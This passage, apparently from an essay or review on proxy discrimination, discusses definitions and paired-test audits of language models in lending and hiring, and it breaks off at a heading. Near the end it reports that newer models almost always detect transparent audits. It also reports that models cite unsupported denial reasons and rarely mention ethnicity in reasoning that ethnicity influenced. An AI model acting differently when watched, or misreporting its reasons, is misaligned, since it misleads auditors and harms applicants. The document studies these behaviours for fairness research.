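A lender could remove every variable that fails Sharma's test and still leave enough information to identify a group. Suppose a group makes up 3% of applicants, and three facts on a form are each three times as common among its members as among other applicants. Each fact alone raises the probability of membership from 3% to about 8.5%, well below the 37% threshold. If the three facts occur independently of each other both within the group and outside it, their Bayes factors multiply to 27. An applicant with all three then has about a 46% probability of belonging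 to the group, which is above the threshold.

Variables that are uninformative alone can also be revealing in combination. In Tschantz's example, the language someone speaks at home indicates much more about whether they are an immigrant once you know which country they live in. Speaking Portuguese at home suggests that someone may be an immigrant if they live in Boston, but not if they live in Lisbon.

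Sharma calls such a set a complex proxy, following Weerts and colleagues (2024), who build a legal argument on capacity and use. Sharma's test covers only single variables. For language models, Sharma suggests training a separate classifier to estimate group membership from the whole input text. This would suit a loan application in which the applicant's surname, school and phrasing each give a small clue. The classifier would measure how much the text reveals about group membership, but not whether the lending model responds to those clues.

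Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) note in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that with enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected group. Almost any detailed loan application is therefore likely to reveal something about the applicant's group membership. If it were objectionable merely that a model's inputs could predict a group, lenders would have to give up most trained models, including those that ignore the combinations of inputs that reveal it.

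### Looking for the proxy inside the calculation

Datta and colleagues look for proxies in a program's steps as well as its inputs. In their definition, a program has proxy use of race if the result of one of its intermediate calculations is a proxy for race, and changing that result while everything else stays the same can change the final decision.

Datta and colleagues illustrate proxy use with a bank that operates in four postcodes, two mostly White and two mostly Black. For simplicity, suppose the postcodes are equally large and completely segregated. If the bank lends only in the two White postcodes, the program that decides on loans must contain a step that separates White postcodes from Black ones. This step reveals race and determines the decision, so it is proxy use. If the bank instead lends in one White postcode and one Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs, the decision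 depends on the postcode but the step carries no information about race. Datta and colleagues do not count this as proxy use, even though the postcode itself still reveals each applicant's race.

Their measure of association works in both directions, so that a strong proxy must predict the group and the group must predict the proxy:

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*).

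Here *X* is the result of the intermediate step and *Z* is the group. *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* once *Z* is known, in bits, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The White-or-Black step scores 1 because its result and race determine each other. The suburb step scores 0. The full postcode scores 0.5 because it determines race, but each race has two possible postcodes. The method therefore identifies the part of the postcode that corresponds to race.

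This feature makes the measure insensitive to rare signals. The university where attendance indicated group membership with 95% certainty would score only about 0.015, because most group members did not go there. An auditor using Datta and colleagues' measure with a high threshold would ignore the university, while Sharma's test with *B* = 19 would flag it. Sharma's result is more relevant to an applicant who attended the university.

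To measure use, Datta and colleagues replace the result of the step for one person with the result for another person chosen at random. The influence of the step is the probability that the decision changes. This measure can uncover discrimination that leaves no gap between groups. They describe a bank that hides its use of race by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably refuse. Suppose half the people in each group want a loan, and the bank makes offers only to interested people in White postcodes and uninterested people in Black postcodes. Half of each group then receives an offer. But changing a person's postcode type reverses the decision, and a random replacement changes the type half the time, so the influence is 0.5.

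A paired test would also catch this bank, because changing the postcode changes the offer for an otherwise identical person. The internal method adds an explanation by identifying a step that separates White areas from Black ones. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a given use is acceptable, for example because of a business need.

The auditor needs access to the program's steps, and the researchers built their software for decision trees, regression formulas and similar models. A large language model performs far more calculations and has no short list of rules to search. The search can also miss many weak proxies that each have a small effect, even when their combined effect is large.

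### Why the proxy predicts the outcome

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. Their definition also requires that the practice be useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it causes that disproportionate harm. In Tschantz's terms, this is capacity-induced use.

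A company can use a proxy deliberately. After laws banned racial discrimination by financial institutions, many US banks and insurers refused to serve mostly African American areas, a practice known as redlining. Selecting by area let them exclude Black customers without mentioning race.

A variable can also act as a proxy without anyone's knowledge. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly increase the risk of some cancers. Members are relatively likely to come from families with these cancers, so membership helps the software predict claims.

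The same Facebook group is a proxy for both genes and race, but Prince and Schwarcz would probably find proxy discrimination only for genes. They test for this by adding the suspected trait to the statistical model. If the insurer knew each person's genetic risk, group membership would probably stop predicting claims. If the insurer knew each person's race instead, membership would predict claims as well as before, assuming that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy. Black customers may still pay more on average, but this would be an accidental effect of how the software detects genetic risk.

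Vocabulary that correlates with religion raises the same issue. A lender's software might give lower scores to applicants who write "God willing" in a comments box. The phrase might predict default only because it identifies members of a religious group with higher default rates, perhaps because employers discriminate against them. If so, the phrase would add nothing once the software knew everyone's religion, and using it would be proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Alternatively, people of any religion might write "I can repay by June, God willing" when they are unsure of their income. The phrase would then still predict default among people of the same religion, and the harm to religious applicants would be a side effect, even though they could lose just as many points as in the first case.

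The condition avoids some odd results. Tschantz discusses a test for the gene variant behind sickle cell disease, which correlates with race. A doctor who uses the test to predict the disease is not using it to find out the patient's race, although the test has some capacity to reveal race. A definition based only on capacity and use would treat the test as a proxy for race.

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why a protected trait might predict an outcome:

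- The trait may cause the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease does so almost without exception, and visits to a support group's website could reveal who carries it.
- The trait may stand in for something that is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, and insurers have had little direct data on how carefully people drive.
- The trait may stand in for something measurable that the software lacks. If a job requires height and the applications do not mention it, the software might use viewing habits to guess an applicant's sex, and sex to guess height.

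The remedy depends on the cause. Adding height to the applications should remove the reason to guess sex, and devices that record sudden braking could make sex less useful for car insurance. No amount of extra data would stop the Huntington's gene from predicting the disease. In practice the causes overlap. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because of measurable habits such as smoking, and probably partly because of social factors that are hard to measure. Prince and Schwarcz admit that it is immensely difficult to predict how likely a particular system is to discriminate by proxy.

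Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintentional proxy discrimination is virtually inevitable when the law bans the use of a trait whose predictive information is not available more directly elsewhere. Software trained only to predict an outcome will tend to recover that information from the remaining data. The argument fits a model trained on repayment records, but it is weaker for a general language model that a lender asks to judge applications, because that model was trained mainly to predict text. It might mark down applicants from a certain postcode because of associations in that text, even if the postcode does not help predict repayment. Using the postcode would then harm applicants without being useful to the lender, so the case might fall outside their definition. A paired test would still detect the effect, which is a good reason not to require usefulness in a general definition of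 bias for language models.

### Changing the proxy in a causal diagram

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines proxies with a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A diagram for the imaginary city might include arrows from race to postcode, from postcode to savings, and from both postcode and savings to the credit score. The arrow from postcode to savings could represent higher insurance premiums in South, which leave residents with less money to save.

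In this framework, a proxy is any effect of the group, direct or indirect, that the researcher chooses to label as one. Kilbertus and colleagues have in mind something observable, such as a name, that correlates strongly with the group but should not affect the decision. Tschantz objects that a proxy need not be an effect of the trait it reveals. His example is an employer that uses willingness to gather shopping carts to predict low healthcare costs. The willingness and the low costs both result from good health, and neither causes the other.

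The diagram makes it possible to distinguish observing a postcode from changing it. The expression

*P*(score | postcode = South)

describes the scores of people who actually live in South. They may differ from people in North in many ways that the postcode did not cause. The expression

*P*(score | do(postcode = South))

describes the scores that would result if someone assigned everyone to South. The "do" removes every arrow that points into the postcode, so race no longer influences where people live. Arrows that leave the postcode remain, so the move can still affect people's savings.

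Kilbertus and colleagues say that a model has no proxy discrimination based on a proxy if

*P*(score | do(proxy = *p*)) = *P*(score | do(proxy = *p*′)) for all values *p* and *p*′.

This differs from a paired test that changes the postcode and holds savings fixed. Suppose living in South reduces a person's savings by $4,000 and the model adds 5 points for every $1,000 saved. If the model does not use the postcode, it passes the paired test. But moving to South would still lower a resident's score by 20 points by reducing their savings, so the model fails Kilbertus and colleagues' test. To pass, it would have to add 20 points for living in South, which would make it fail the paired test.

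The disagreement is about whether savings are a legitimate input even when the postcode has reduced them. Cook and Kazinnik's definition of bias treats savings as a hard input, and therefore as legitimate. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition counts any effect that passes through the proxy as bias. To apply it, an evaluator needs to know how the proxy affects the other inputs, and for most loan applications nobody has a reliable diagram of those effects.

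The researchers also consider a stricter approach, which treats every path from the group to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one whose influence the evaluator accepts as fair. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate schools admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in the 1970s. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better, but they applied more often to competitive departments. If the evaluator accepts choice of department as a resolving variable, the overall gap may not indicate discrimination.

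Kilbertus and colleagues prove that statistics about groups, inputs and outcomes cannot settle such questions in general, because different causal diagrams can produce identical data. An evaluator therefore needs other evidence to support the diagram, and a moral argument for accepting a variable as fair.

### Whether anyone can change race and hold everything else fixed

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that these diagrams often misrepresent what a social group is. An arrow from sex to choice of department implies that the two are separate, and that the pattern of choices could change without changing what sex means. Researchers call this assumption modularity because it treats the parts of the diagram like separately replaceable components.

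Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main comparison is with religion. Belief in the authority of the Pope and attendance at Mass are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, which they call a constitutive relation. These beliefs and practices are not simply effects of being Catholic, in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, it would make little sense to study the effect of "being Catholic" as though the category had stayed the same.

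They think sex and race are similar. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society is that people expect men to be suited to mathematics, encourage boys to study it and treat women who choose it as unusual. A calculation of how a university would treat women if men and women chose departments at equal rates describes a society in which sex has a different meaning, so it may be of little use for judging discrimination in the existing one.

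The same argument could apply to neighbourhood and schooling. Segregated housing and unequal schools have shaped what it means to be Black in the United States, so it may be a mistake to treat neighbourhood and schooling as separate consequences of a personal trait. If so, the instruction "change the applicant's race and hold everything else fixed" has no clear meaning. The changed applicant might be a White person who grew up in the same segregated area, or one who grew up where a White family with the same income would probably have lived, and neither is obviously the same applicant with only race altered.

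Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the objection to counterfactuals that don't use causal diagrams. They consider the claim that a woman named Nora would have received a loan if she had not been Latina. Judging this claim requires imagining situations that resemble the real one except for Nora's ethnicity. But similarity is vague, and whether the claim is true can depend on what else is kept the same.

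An evaluator can reply that a test need not change anyone's race. Kilbertus and colleagues make a similar point by separating race from proxies such as a name or the languages someone speaks at home. An experimenter can replace one name with another on a loan application and record the two answers, which doesn't require an agreed definition of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism, which they say also applies to Kilbertus and colleagues' work, has much less force against this limited kind of test, because a language model receives only text and the experimenter knows exactly which words changed.

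Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that it is easy to tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but doesn't attend Mass, and then observe the decision. But they object to the claim that this experiment isolates the effect of being Catholic from everything associated with it. They think that most interpretations of the classic audit study, in which researchers send employers or landlords matched applications, make this mistake.

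On this reply, a paired test therefore measures only the effect of a particular signal in a particular document on a particular model, not "the effect of race". If a name changes the interest rate by 10 basis points and a university changes it by 30, neither figure is the effect of race, because each signal has its own associations. The test also leaves out any disadvantage that has already affected the applicant's income, savings or credit score, because the experimenter holds those fixed.

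The evaluator must also explain why a change in response to a name counts as social bias. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be unfair, but it would not be discrimination in the same sense as rejecting women, because attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. A paired test could detect either effect equally easily. To classify the effect of sex as social bias and the earlobe effect as an arbitrary error, an evaluator needs an account of which groups matter in a society and why, even if the definition of bias does not refer to the model's internal workings.

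## Loan experiments that state race or suggest it by university or neighbourhood

Cook and Kazinnik varied the model, the signal and the other information on the form, all of which affect the result of a paired test. They tested five models that anyone could download in July 2024, from Mistral v0.3, with 7 billion parameters, to Command R+, with 104 billion. To create applicants, they measured how income, debt, credit scores and other details varied together in real mortgage applications from 2019, then generated 200 artificial profiles with the same pattern. They discarded three that were near-duplicates or implausible, such as an applicant over 100 years old.

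The experiments used two prompts. The short one described a Black or white man walking into a bank for a loan and gave only his credit score. The long one described a mortgage application, with the applicant's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio, the size of the loan, and its ratio to the property's value. A second version of each prompt replaced the stated race with Howard University or Brigham Young University. Software restricted each model's answer to a number, so no model could refuse to quote a rate.

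The table shows the average number of extra basis points each model charged the Black applicant or the Howard graduate. The number in brackets is how many of the 197 profiles received two different rates.

| Model | Short form, race stated | Short form, university | Long form, race stated | Long form, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 (70) | 42 (58) | 5 (43) | 4 (13) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 (31) | 1 (18) | 32 (34) | 16 (28) |
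| Mistral v0.3 | 20 (100) | 27 (58) | 14 (46) | 1 (21) |
| Command R | −97 (176) | −13 (137) | 23 (70) | 12 (101) |
| Command R+ | 10 (107) | 24 (84) | 16 (82) | 12 (51) |

On the long form, all five models charged Black applicants more, by 5 to 32 basis points on average, and Howard graduates more, by 1 to 16. But most applicants got the same rate either way. When the form stated race, Llama 3.1 70B changed its quote for only 34 of the 197 profiles, by an average of about 185 basis points. On a $285,000 loan, that is roughly $5,300 of extra interest in the first year. Command R+ changed 82 quotes, by an average of about 38 basis points. An auditor who tried ten random profiles on Llama 3.1 70B would have about a one in seven chance of seeing no difference.

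Cook and Kazinnik compare these gaps with Popick's 2022 study of human lending, which found a racial gap of 13.1 basis points before accounting for applicants' finances and 6.5 basis points after. The lower figure is the better benchmark for the long form, since a paired test holds finances fixed. With race stated, four of the five models exceeded both figures. With the university signal, three exceeded 6.5 basis points but only Llama 3.1 70B exceeded 13.1, although the paper's text says three models exceeded the higher figure. The tables have no confidence intervals, so gaps as small as Mistral's one basis point may not be meaningful.

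### More information and different questions

Cook and Kazinnik's table only partly supports their conclusion that extra financial information narrows the racial gap, which would fit statistical discrimination. The longer form made differences rarer in most tests, but it didn't reliably shrink the average gap. With race stated, the gap fell sharply for Llama 3.1 8B and slightly for Mistral, but it more than doubled for Llama 3.1 70B and grew for Command R+. Command R's gap changed direction, so a lender that tested the model on the short form and used it on the long one would have been wrong about which group it favoured.

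The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In a separate test, Cook and Kazinnik gave Mistral the short form with credit scores from 500 to 850 and asked both what rate to charge and whether to approve the loan. At scores below 600, the model generally quoted Black applicants higher rates but was more confident about approving them. An auditor who looked only at approvals would have reported a bias in favour of Black applicants.

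### What else differs between Howard and Brigham Young

Swapping Brigham Young University for Howard University in a loan application changes the region and reputation of the school as well as the applicant's probable race and religion. Brigham Young is in Utah and Howard is in Washington, DC, and their graduates may tend to enter different professions and live in different places. A model might offer a Brigham Young graduate a lower interest rate because its training text associates Latter-day Saints with thrift, and the result would look the same as a penalty on the Howard graduate for being Black.

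The size of the effect is only weak evidence of whether the models treat the university as a sign of race. On the long form, the university changed the average rate less than stated race did in all five models, as expected if they treated it as a less certain sign of race. On the short form, however, Mistral and Command R+ penalised the Howard graduate more than the applicant described as Black. The universities' other associations may have added to the effect. Alternatively, the developers may have trained the models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and that caution may not extend to university names.

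The counts for Command R are too uncertain to show whether the university is just a fainter signal of race. If it were, it should probably have changed fewer quotes than stated race did. The paper first reports that, on the long form, the university changed 101 quotes and stated race changed 70. But a later table reverses the comparison, with 55 changes for the university and 64 for stated race.

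Comparing more universities would help show whether race explains the difference in rates. A researcher could replace Brigham Young with a mostly white university that has no religious affiliation, or compare Howard with another university in Washington that has a similar reputation and few Black students. If Howard graduates still paid more in every comparison, race would be a more convincing explanation. Cook and Kazinnik's measurements inside a model suggest that it associated the two universities' names with race, but it could do so without using that association to set the rate.

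### A similar test on a real lender

*Educational Redlining* (2020) describes a similar, earlier swap that the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, made on a lender serving real customers. The group used the public rate-quote tool of Upstart, an online lender, to request quotes for refinancing $30,000 of student debt. It changed only the university of a fictional applicant, a 24-year-old analyst in New York City with a salary of $50,000 and savings of $5,000.

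For a five-year loan, Upstart quoted the New York University graduate an annual rate of 16.34% and a fee of $1,231. It quoted the Howard graduate 21.29% and a fee of $1,960, so the Howard graduate would have paid about $3,500 more in total. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has a large Hispanic student population, would have paid $1,724 more than the New York University graduate. The gap was much smaller for a three-year loan, on which the Howard graduate would have paid $583 more than the New York University graduate.

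Upstart disputed the comparison. Relman Colfax, a law firm that later monitored Upstart under an agreement with the Center and another civil rights group, summarised both sides in 2021 without taking a position. Upstart said that the Center had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, all using one person's credit report. It said that both the credit report and its own model had changed in that time, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. It also said that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants. The Center replied that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its report covered.

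Even if Upstart's estimate was right, about half of the difference would remain, or around $1,750 in the Howard comparison if the estimate applied equally to every pair. The dispute shows an advantage of testing a downloaded model, which stays the same until the researcher changes it. An outsider who tests a live lender should send the paired requests as close together as possible, then repeat the first one at the end to check that its quote hasn't changed.

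Upstart's system, unlike the language models, had a public explanation for the effect, because the company had described it to a group of US senators. *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, published by Senator Warren's office in July 2020, reports that Upstart sorted universities into eight groups by the average admission-test score of their incoming students and used the group as an input to its model. The lowest group had 999 schools and the highest had seven. More than 95% of historically Black colleges and universities were in the bottom half of the ranking.

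Upstart's model could therefore charge a Howard graduate more without estimating the applicant's race. Under Cook and Kazinnik's definition this is still bias, because the university is a group signal and the quote changed with it. It would be taste-based discrimination only if dislike of a group had influenced the design. It would be proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition if test scores helped to predict repayment partly because they reflected race.

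Upstart later stopped using test scores and grouped universities by their graduates' average income instead. It also made an adjustment for any university where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. Suppose graduates of these universities earned $50,000 on average and graduates of all others earned $60,000. The model would treat a university in the first category whose graduates earned $55,000 like one in the second whose graduates earned $66,000, because both are 10% above their category's average. Howard, where about 89% of students were Black, met the 80% threshold, but New Mexico State did not. Of the two universities in the Center's headline comparison, the adjustment would therefore have helped only Howard.

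These changes came before the monitor, Relman Colfax, began its own tests. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs worked as close proxies for race, but it found lower approval rates for Black applicants. These findings can't settle whether the 2020 quotes were accurate, because the monitor tested a different version of the model.

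Like Upstart, the student lender Earnest judged applicants partly by their university. Until September 2017, it scored refinancing applicants partly by the average student loan default rate at the institution they had attended. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged in a 2025 settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White ones. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million over this and other allegations, all of which it denied. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried*, an amended federal credit rule removed the "effects test", which covered unintended effects of this kind, on July 21, 2026, but kept liability for the intentional use of proxies.

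### The same application in two neighbourhoods

The neighbourhood experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used 8,373 applications that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had denied in 2023. All came from census tracts, small areas with a few thousand residents each, where at least half of residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. In the matching White tracts, at least 70% of residents were White.

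The researchers then gave each application to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two versions of the neighbourhood and four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. They used McNemar's test to check whether a gap was larger than chance would explain. The test excludes applications whose minority and White versions got the same decision. Among the rest, it checks whether the minority version was denied more often than the White version.

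The largest gap was Llama-3.1-8B's 20.6 percentage points for Hispanic areas of New York. This group had 373 applications, so at least 77 applicants would have got a loan only with the White area's details. The next table covers all 15 combinations of state and group. The first column of figures shows how many had a statistically significant gap, and the others show the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, under each instruction.

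| Model | Significant gaps, out of 15 | No extra instruction | "Be fair and follow the law" | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "Act as a fair-lending examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The applications are real but not typical, because lenders had already denied all of them. Cook and Kazinnik found that Mistral's treatment of Black and white applicants differed most at low credit scores, and neighbourhood may also matter most at low scores. If so, the gaps would be smaller among ordinary applicants, many of whom would get a loan wherever they lived. The researchers also changed applications in only one direction, giving those from minority areas the details of white areas. They could check the result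 by doing the reverse.

### A labelled neighbourhood

The two forms in each pair differed only in the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and its "minority population" percentage. The experiment therefore tests whether a model uses a racial statistic it is given, not whether it could infer the same information from a street name or postcode.

The form also didn't say which minority lived in the area or which state it was in, so a model could not have been reacting to words like "Hispanic" or "New York". Agarwal and colleagues report larger gaps for Black and Hispanic areas than for Asian ones, but this can't show that the models distinguished between the groups. The threshold for an Asian area was only 30%, so those forms may often have shown a lower minority percentage. The applicants' finances may also have differed, with more borderline cases in some groups than in others.

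Income is a smaller complication. The researchers accepted a White tract if its relative income was within 10% of the original tract's, so some pairs differed slightly in income as well as racial composition. This income difference probably can't account for a gap of 20 points, but it might contribute to the smaller gaps.

A lender could fix this particular form by deleting the two lines about the neighbourhood. Both versions of each application would then be identical, and a model with no randomness would give them the same answer. The problem would remain for any form that included an address, a name or a university.

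### Extra reasons for denial

When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority area. The difference was significant in 14 of the 15 combinations for Llama-3.1-8B and in 12 for Mistral-7B, which had almost no gap in its decisions.

Some of the models' reasons for denying loans had little support in the application form. Llama-3.1-8B cited inadequate collateral (the property that secures the loan) in 39.7% of denials for Hispanic areas of New York, compared with 25.4% when the same applications carried a White area's details. The ratio of the loan to the property's value was identical in both versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited insufficient cash in 35.3% of denials for the same Hispanic areas and 18.0% for the White areas they were compared with, though the form contained nothing about savings.

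Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the models were copying the habits of human lenders. They compared each model's reasons with the real lender's using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared reasons divided by the number of distinct reasons across both lists. If the lender cited debts and cash while the model cited debts, collateral and credit history, they would share one of four reasons, for a score of 0.25. The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. When the models had no extra instruction, their reasons for the minority version never matched the lender's better than their reasons for the White version did, even though the lender had seen the minority version. The added reasons therefore seem to come mostly from the models.

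### Telling the model to be fair

None of the three instructions reduced the gap in all four models. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner widened its gap, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse when told to be fair and follow the law. Under that instruction, Qwen2.5-7B also gave vaguer reasons for denials in minority areas. In Black areas of Illinois, it cited "Other" in 68.1% of denials, compared with 41.7% for the White versions, and gave fewer reasons overall.

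Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025) took real mortgage applications, changed the stated race and the credit score, and found that language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. The disparities were largest for riskier loans and applicants with low credit scores. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*.

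The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why the instructions worked in one and not the other. When the form states race, a model told to be unbiased can easily identify what it should disregard. A neighbourhood statistic may be harder to disregard, particularly if the form has no credit score and gives the model little else to use. Bowen and colleagues warn that bias may be subtler and harder to correct when a model has to infer race from a name or ZIP code. Agarwal and colleagues' models were also small and were given an unfamiliar prompt format. A useful next test would give the same models both kinds of signal and the same instructions.

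Cook and Kazinnik suspect that instructions can hide bias without removing it. Because they define bias only by outputs, their suspicion is best read as a prediction that the gap will return when the form is reworded. A lender can test this by rewording the form and running the pairs again.

### Street addresses and postcodes

None of these experiments changes only the street address or postcode on a loan application, although most real applications include one. A related 2026 paper, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, examines how well models can infer ethnicity from records such as those of North Carolina voters, where location is one of the clues. It does not examine whether models use such clues when making decisions.

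*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) gives models a home buyer's race and studies which neighbourhoods they recommend in New York, Houston, Chicago and Los Angeles. This can reveal racial steering, in which models recommend different neighbourhoods to buyers of different races. Because the neighbourhood is the model's answer rather than part of the prompt, the experiment can't show how a lender's model would react to an applicant's postcode.

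A direct test would have to account for other differences between postcodes, such as house prices and flood risk. Agarwal and colleagues' method of matching areas by city and income would be a good starting point. The researcher could run each application twice, once with only the postcode and once with the area's minority percentage added. If the gap appeared only in the second version, the model would probably be responding to the stated percentage rather than inferring the area's racial composition from the postcode.

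### Newer models and actual lenders

The evidence of an effect is strong for the models tested, but it is much harder to apply the sizes of the gaps to newer systems, and even the direction may differ. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a more recent model, favoured minority applicants by about 6 percentage points across 1,490 tests when loan applications stated their ethnicity. The model's written reasoning mentioned ethnicity as a factor in only 1.7% of cases.

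Newer models may also detect that they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) varied applicants' names in lending and other tasks and found that five models almost always detected a transparent audit. A form that states race and little else closely resembles a test, so a small gap on such a form is weak evidence about ordinary applications. University names are less conspicuous, but none of the studies described here tests them on a current frontier model.

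Unlike in all of these experiments, lenders also don't normally let a language model decide a loan by itself. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge this and present their set-up as a worst case. A lender would usually have a full credit report and might have a person review the decision. That person could correct the model's mistake or be influenced by it, for example if the model wrote the summary of the application. To find out which happens, an auditor would need to have the model summarise versions of the same application with different group signals, give the summaries to loan officers, and compare their decisions.

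## Hiring experiments that change only the applicant's name

Economists ran paired tests on employers long before anyone could run them on a language model. They answered job advertisements with invented applications, varied the applicant's name and counted the replies. Most audits of language models in hiring copy this design, and some reuse the same names.

### Experiments on human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Most employers received four, two with names that sounded White, such as Emily Walsh, and two with names that sounded African American, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African American-sounding names. A White-sounding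 name therefore brought 50% more callbacks, about the same increase that eight extra years of experience would have brought.

Most employers showed no preference for either group. For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback, and for another 5% the employer called back equal numbers from each group. The gap came from the remaining 12%, made up of the 8.4% of all advertisements where the employer favoured the White-sounding names and the 3.5% where the employer favoured the Black-sounding ones.

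A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that the usual theories of taste-based and statistical discrimination do not easily explain this. If employers used race to fill in missing information, good credentials should have helped Black applicants more. They suggest that some employers with many résumés to read may have stopped when they saw a Black-sounding name. A language model processes the whole application before it answers, so this explanation couldn't apply to a model even if it showed the same gap.

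Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The 20% of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

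### What a name suggests besides race

Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were much more common in one racial group than the other. They asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black in the birth records, but many people didn't perceive them that way, so the researchers dropped them. Kline and colleagues added names from North Carolina speeding tickets and distinctive surnames from the census, which gave them about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender, enough that a single unusual name can't determine the result.

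A pretest of this kind shows that readers infer race from a name, but Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* that names can also signal education, income and citizenship. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for an effect of social class using the education of mothers who had chosen each name. Only 31% of Black girls named Latonya had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 77% of those named Aisha. If employers were reacting to class, applicants named Latonya should have done worse, but they got callbacks 9.1% of the time and those named Aisha 2.2%. Across all the names, those chosen by better-educated mothers got no more callbacks. This evidence is limited, with only nine names in each race and gender group, but Kline and colleagues also found no significant differences between names within a group.

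These checks concern human employers, and a language model may have learned other associations. Vohra and Ravikiran note that people rate some names as more foreign than others, so a model that gave an Asian name a lower score might be reacting to a presumed immigrant background. Names also suggest an age. Someone born in 1975 was a plausible junior applicant in 2001 but is about 50 now, so an audit that reuses the old lists tests the names of one generation. If the White and Black names come from the same years, age alone shouldn't create a racial gap, but the names may not fit the profile of a recent graduate.

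Testing a language model instead of a human reader adds a problem, because software splits a rare name into more tokens than a common one, and the model has seen the rare name less often in its training text. An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, found that a name's demographic associations and how software splits it both contributed to differences in how models treated people. If the Black names in an experiment are rarer than the White ones, a penalty for unfamiliar names would look like a penalty for race. Researchers can reduce this risk by matching the names on frequency and number of tokens.

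Researchers can also pretest names on the models. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, built résumés that signalled a group through a name, pronouns, memberships and other details, and asked four models to identify the group. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98.5% of the time. They did so for the White version only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. A test that compares "Black" and "White" résumés may therefore be comparing a Black applicant with one whose race is unclear to the model.

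The rest of a résumé can also signal the applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés and reports a recovery rate of 0.757 for ethnic and cultural background from the prose, even though every version listed the same languages. A new name on a real person's résumé may therefore contradict clues elsewhere in the text. For such reasons, some audits describe their groups cautiously. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which uses 320 first names, treats labels such as "Black female" as shorthand for what a name signals, not as facts about a person.

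### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

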